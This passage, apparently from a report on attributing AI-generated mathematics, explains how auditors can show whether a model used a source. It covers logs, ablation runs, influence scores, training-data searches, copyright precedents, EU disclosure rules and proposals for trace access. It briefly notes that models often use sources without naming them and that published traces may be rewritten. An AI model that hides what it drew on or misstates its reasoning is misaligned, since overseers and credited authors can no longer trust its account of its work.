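The evidence that a model read a source is a log. An auditor can write "The logs show that an agent opened Brandt's note" if the log includes the text the agent received. An address alone isn't enough, because the page may have failed to load or contained only an abstract. Even with the full text, the log doesn't support "The model got the lemma from Brandt's note." The auditor can add "The lemma first appears in the logs four minutes after an agent opened the note" so that readers can judge how suggestive the timing is. If the only evidence is a name in the trace, the auditor can write only "The model named Brandt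 while working on Lemma 4."

To claim that a model's output depends on something in its context, an auditor needs repeated runs with and without it. Suppose a lemma appears in 46 of 50 proofs when Brandt's note is available and in 9 of 50 when it isn't. The auditor can write, "Removing the note cut the share of proofs that use the lemma from 92 to 18 percent," with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 61 to 87 percentage points for the difference. "The model couldn't have found the lemma without Brandt" would be false, since it did so in nine runs. Because the published proof is a single run, the auditor can say only that it probably depended on the note.

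Dependence on a training source is harder to establish. An influence score lets an auditor report a ranking, such as "EK-FAC ranked Brandt's note 12th of 40,000 candidate documents for the passage that states the lemma," but not a share, such as "Brandt's note contributed 8 percent of the proof." Scores don't divide a proof into shares, because some are negative and forty near-copies can each score close to zero. To claim that the proof depended on a training source, the auditor needs results from retrained models and should list everything the developer removed, as in "3 of 20 models retrained without the note and the 40 textbooks that repeat it proved the theorem, compared with 15 of 20 retrained with them."

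Judgements about credit depend on who had an idea first and on the customs of the field, so an auditor should report them separately from findings about the model. An auditor can write "The paper should cite Brandt's 1983 note for Lemma 4" without evidence about training. To write "OpenAI plagiarised Brandt", the auditor needs evidence of how the lemma reached the company's proof and, under the mathematical societies' definitions, of what someone there knew. If Brandt never published the lemma, the auditor may only be able to make a conditional claim, such as "If her draft contributed to the proof, the company should credit her."

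### Claims that a source was not used

An auditor can't conclude that the model did not use Brandt's note just because the trace does not mention Brandt. Models often use a source without naming it, and a company may have rewritten the trace.

A denial can also be true without ruling out every way a model could have drawn on someone's work. Scientific American reported that Bubeck told reporters in September, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." That covers what OpenAI's staff typed into the model, but not what the agents found for themselves or what the model learned in training. The company's written announcement also covered what the agents found, but not what the model learned in training.

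Several kinds of record could support a stronger denial. Retrieval logs that cover every agent and every message can support the claim "No agent opened the note during the run." To rule out training as the source, a developer would need a manifest listing every document in every dataset it used, with dates and hashes. The manifest would have to cover all stages of training and every older model that generated synthetic text for the new one. A manifest for pretraining alone could miss a conversation that the developer added during fine-tuning.

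An auditor with access to the training data can also search it for paraphrases, and can measure how well the search works by hiding test passages in it. If the auditor rewrites 200 known lemmas in new notation, hides them and finds 194, the search misses about 3 percent of such passages. The auditor can then responsibly write, "We found no version of the lemma, using a search that found 97 percent of test paraphrases." Without the test, finding nothing could just mean that the search was poor.

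Dated checkpoints can also help show whether a model needed a particular source. Suppose Brandt first typed her draft into a chatbot in March, and the developer still has a checkpoint from February. If the February version proves the theorem by the same method without web access, the model didn't need her draft to find that proof. The version that wrote the published proof could still have used the draft, but Brandt could no longer claim that "it could only have come from me." If the February version failed, that would be weak evidence for Brandt, because an earlier version may be less capable.

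Retraining a smaller model without the disputed conversations takes less compute than retraining the original. The result can support the claim that leaving them out made no measurable difference to a model with 7 billion weights. It doesn't establish that this holds for a much larger model, particularly if the small one can't prove the theorem with or without them. If the developer added user conversations only in a late stage of training, it could instead retrain the original model from the checkpoint before that stage, leaving out the disputed ones, which would be a closer test.

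If OpenAI had done the work, Sellke could have told Thom what the search covered in a reply three sentences longer than the original: "We searched every dataset used to train this model, and the models that generated its synthetic data, for your conversations from January to July. We searched by account and by content, and found nothing. In testing, the content search found 97 percent of paraphrases. The logs show that the model did not open any user conversations while solving the problem."

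### How courts infer copying

Courts decide similar questions when a songwriter claims that someone copied their song. In the United States, a claimant who can't prove copying directly can instead show both that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The defendant can reply with evidence of independent creation, which is a complete defence.

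In *Selle v. Gibb*, a jury found that the Bee Gees had copied Ronald Selle's song in "How Deep Is Your Love". Selle had performed his song a few times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed in 1984, because only speculation connected Selle's song with the band. The Bee Gees had also submitted as evidence a tape of themselves working out their tune, although it didn't capture the very beginning. Similarly, a reasoning trace can document how a proof took shape without showing where the first idea came from.

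Access to a source is much weaker evidence of dependence for a model trained on a large part of the web than for a person. Courts have met a milder version of this problem with people. In 2020 a federal appeals court, ruling on Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", dropped a rule that had let claimants prove less similarity if they could prove more access, partly because access has become so easy to show in the digital age. An auditor should therefore give little weight to the fact that a paper was online for ten years, and much more to a shared mistake or a shared odd choice of labels.

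Copyright law also recognises copying that the copier doesn't remember. In 1976 a New York court held that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". His case resembles that of a model that reproduces an argument without naming its author. But copyright protects wording, not ideas, so Brandt could object to copied sentences but not to someone else's use of her lemma. The courts' way of weighing evidence is therefore more useful to her than the legal remedy.

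### Three levels of access

How far an auditor can go depends mostly on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An earlier work contains the idea; the model can reproduce a passage; supplying a text changes the model's answers | What the model read during the disputed run; whether a work was absent from training |
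| Original traces and complete logs | Which sources the model named; which texts entered its context, and in what order | Whether a text was in the training data |
| Weights, data and training records | Whether a text was in the data; how attribution methods rank it; with retraining, whether similar models depend on it | The effect of one text among many near-copies; certainty about a single run |

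An auditor with access only to outputs can also run a canary test if the author planted a string and the service reveals token probabilities. For the disputed proofs of 2026, outsiders had less access than in the first row, because the models were internal and nobody else could query them. They could compare OpenAI's papers with earlier ones, which was enough to show that Miller deserved a citation, but they could only guess about Thom's conversations.

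At the second level, an auditor has to do more than read logs, so a developer that shares them should also let the auditor rerun the model with a page removed. At the third level, an auditor still has to choose which claims are worth testing. Searching the training data for a draft takes much less work than retraining the model without that draft, and if a reliable search finds nothing, retraining may be unnecessary.

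### Reporting error rates and comparison sets

"The test was positive" is almost meaningless without the false positive rate, and testers often estimate that rate from too few texts. Suppose none of n comparison texts gives a false alarm. The highest false positive rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

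An auditor who wants to report a false positive rate below 1 percent needs about 300 comparison texts with no false alarms. With only five, as in the study of O'Reilly books, finding no false alarms would still be consistent with a false positive rate of 45 percent.

The number of documents tested matters just as much. If an auditor tests m papers that the model never saw, each with a false positive rate α, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

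1 − (1 − α)^m.

If an auditor tests 200 papers with a false positive rate of 1 percent each, the chance of at least one false positive is 87 percent, assuming the tests are independent. To keep that chance near 1 percent, the auditor would need a false positive rate of 0.005 percent per paper, and about 60,000 comparison texts to confirm it. An author who tests all her papers and reports only the one that tested positive has the same problem on a smaller scale.

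The report should also explain how the auditor chose the comparison texts and how they differ from the disputed one in date, subject and fame. Choosing the published version at random before publication avoids most of the problems these differences cause. Suppose Brandt had drawn the published version of a new note at random from 1,000 possible versions. An auditor could write, "The published version had the third-lowest loss of 1,000. If the model never trained on it, the chance of it ranking among the three lowest is 0.3 percent. We tested 12 of the author's papers in this way." The last sentence matters because the chance that at least one of 12 unseen papers would rank that low is about 3.5 percent.

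An auditor who reports influence scores should also give the method, the share of the training data it searched, and how often it found planted sources in the same model. The share matters because finding no influential document in a sample of 5 million is a much weaker result than finding none in all the training data. For traces, the auditor should give the number of runs and identify the judge, since different judges can produce very different disclosure rates from the same traces.

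### Existing rules and proposals

#### Summaries of training data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It must cover every stage of training, including user data and synthetic data, but it doesn't have to identify individual works. Developers must list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Brandt might learn from the summary that a developer had crawled a certain digital library, but not that the developer had trained on her note.

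The template also leaves out material that a model reads only while answering, although the European Commission accepts that such material may significantly influence the output. A summary is due the day a model goes on the EU market, so an unreleased model like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't need one.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is less detailed than the template requires. It lists categories of website, such as academic and patent repositories, instead of the required domain names. On user data, OpenAI answers "no" for interactions with the model itself and "yes" for its other products, then explains that it "may use" conversations with ChatGPT and Codex. Someone in Thom's position could learn that conversations like his were eligible for training, but not whether OpenAI had used his.

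Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 measures for grading public summaries of training content. In January 2026 they found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Many have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+, and Apertus, a Swiss model, A and A+.

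The grades are somewhat harsh, because Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as mandatory. They also grade the summaries without access to the training data, so a high grade doesn't confirm that a summary is true. Still, the Apertus summary shows that a developer can fill in the template properly.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. But the office won't check whether a developer used a particular work. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they trained on protected content from a particular domain. California has a similar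 law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions.

#### Access to traces

In the November 2026 version of their proposal on traces, Davies and Bearman ask developers to make five disclosures. Developers would give vetted outsiders access to original traces and relevant details of the model's architecture. They would also report how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour their monitors miss, and how much the traces help those monitors.

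The proposal is about safety, but its first item would help an auditor of sources more than anything in the EU template, because it would show whether a name in a published trace was in the original. For this purpose, it would also need to include complete retrieval logs and the rates at which the model names sources it used and sources it didn't use. Davies and Bearman describe a recent OpenAI report that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside agents' traces, presumably because the originals were hard to follow. An auditor should quote the original alongside any such interpretation, because the interpretation is itself a rewritten trace.

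#### Demands from mathematicians

In *A Modest Proposal*, published the day after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Peter Woit (2026) of Columbia University argues that mathematicians should borrow a standard from experimental science. He asks anyone who publishes a proof found by AI agents to explain how they used them. He wants to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. He later welcomed a similar call from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

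One reader objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that reproducibility wasn't his point, and that mathematicians need to understand how these tools produce results. One could also reply that an auditor settling a dispute over sources needs a record of what happened, even if nobody can reproduce it. Another commenter, Peter Shor, recalled a researcher who heard about someone's problem and approach, then posted a similar result, and little could be done to correct the record. Developers can keep far better records of what their agents do than people keep of their conversations.

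Thom asks more narrowly for the basis of OpenAI's denial. He wants the company to disclose the relevant product and privacy settings, the datasets and checkpoints, and what it means by "de-identified data derived from" usage. The settings would show which of his conversations were eligible for training. The datasets and checkpoints would show whether OpenAI used those conversations, and when. The definition would show whether OpenAI could keep a summary or paraphrase of a conversation after removing his name. His list should also include the sources of any synthetic data and, because he asked about access as well as training, the retrieval logs.

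### Objections from developers

Privacy is the strongest objection to opening these records to the public, since training sets and logs may contain other people's conversations. But a search for one person's work doesn't require publishing the records. A trusted third party could run the search on the developer's computers and report only the matches. This would also protect a claimant like Brandt, who might not want to give an unpublished draft to the company she suspects but could give it to the auditor.

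Developers also want to protect trade secrets. The European Commission accepts this as a reason to withhold the exact mix of training data, and its template doesn't require developers to disclose it. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that competitors could train their own models on original traces, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information missing from the final answer. They would therefore limit access to vetted groups such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations. Several developers have already shared internal models and original traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said it may share original traces for a specific safety purpose. Neither arrangement was designed for disputes over credit, so developers would have to agree to that use.

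The cost of providing evidence depends on the type. OpenAI's agents generated about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted in September. At roughly four bytes each, that is 1.2 terabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The pages the agents read would take up more space, but OpenAI could log just an address and a hash for each page if it kept the cached copy of the internet that the agents used. Retraining is far more expensive, and a developer could reasonably refuse to do it for every complaint. It could first ask for the evidence a court would want from a songwriter alleging copying: a dated draft, a plausible way the draft could have reached the model, and a specific match that public work doesn't explain.

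A third-party auditor chosen and paid by the developer may still be too trusting, and it can examine only the records it receives. Even hashes published before the dispute wouldn't reveal a dataset that the developer had left out of the hashed records. The auditor's report should therefore state who paid for the work and list every record the auditor requested but did not receive.
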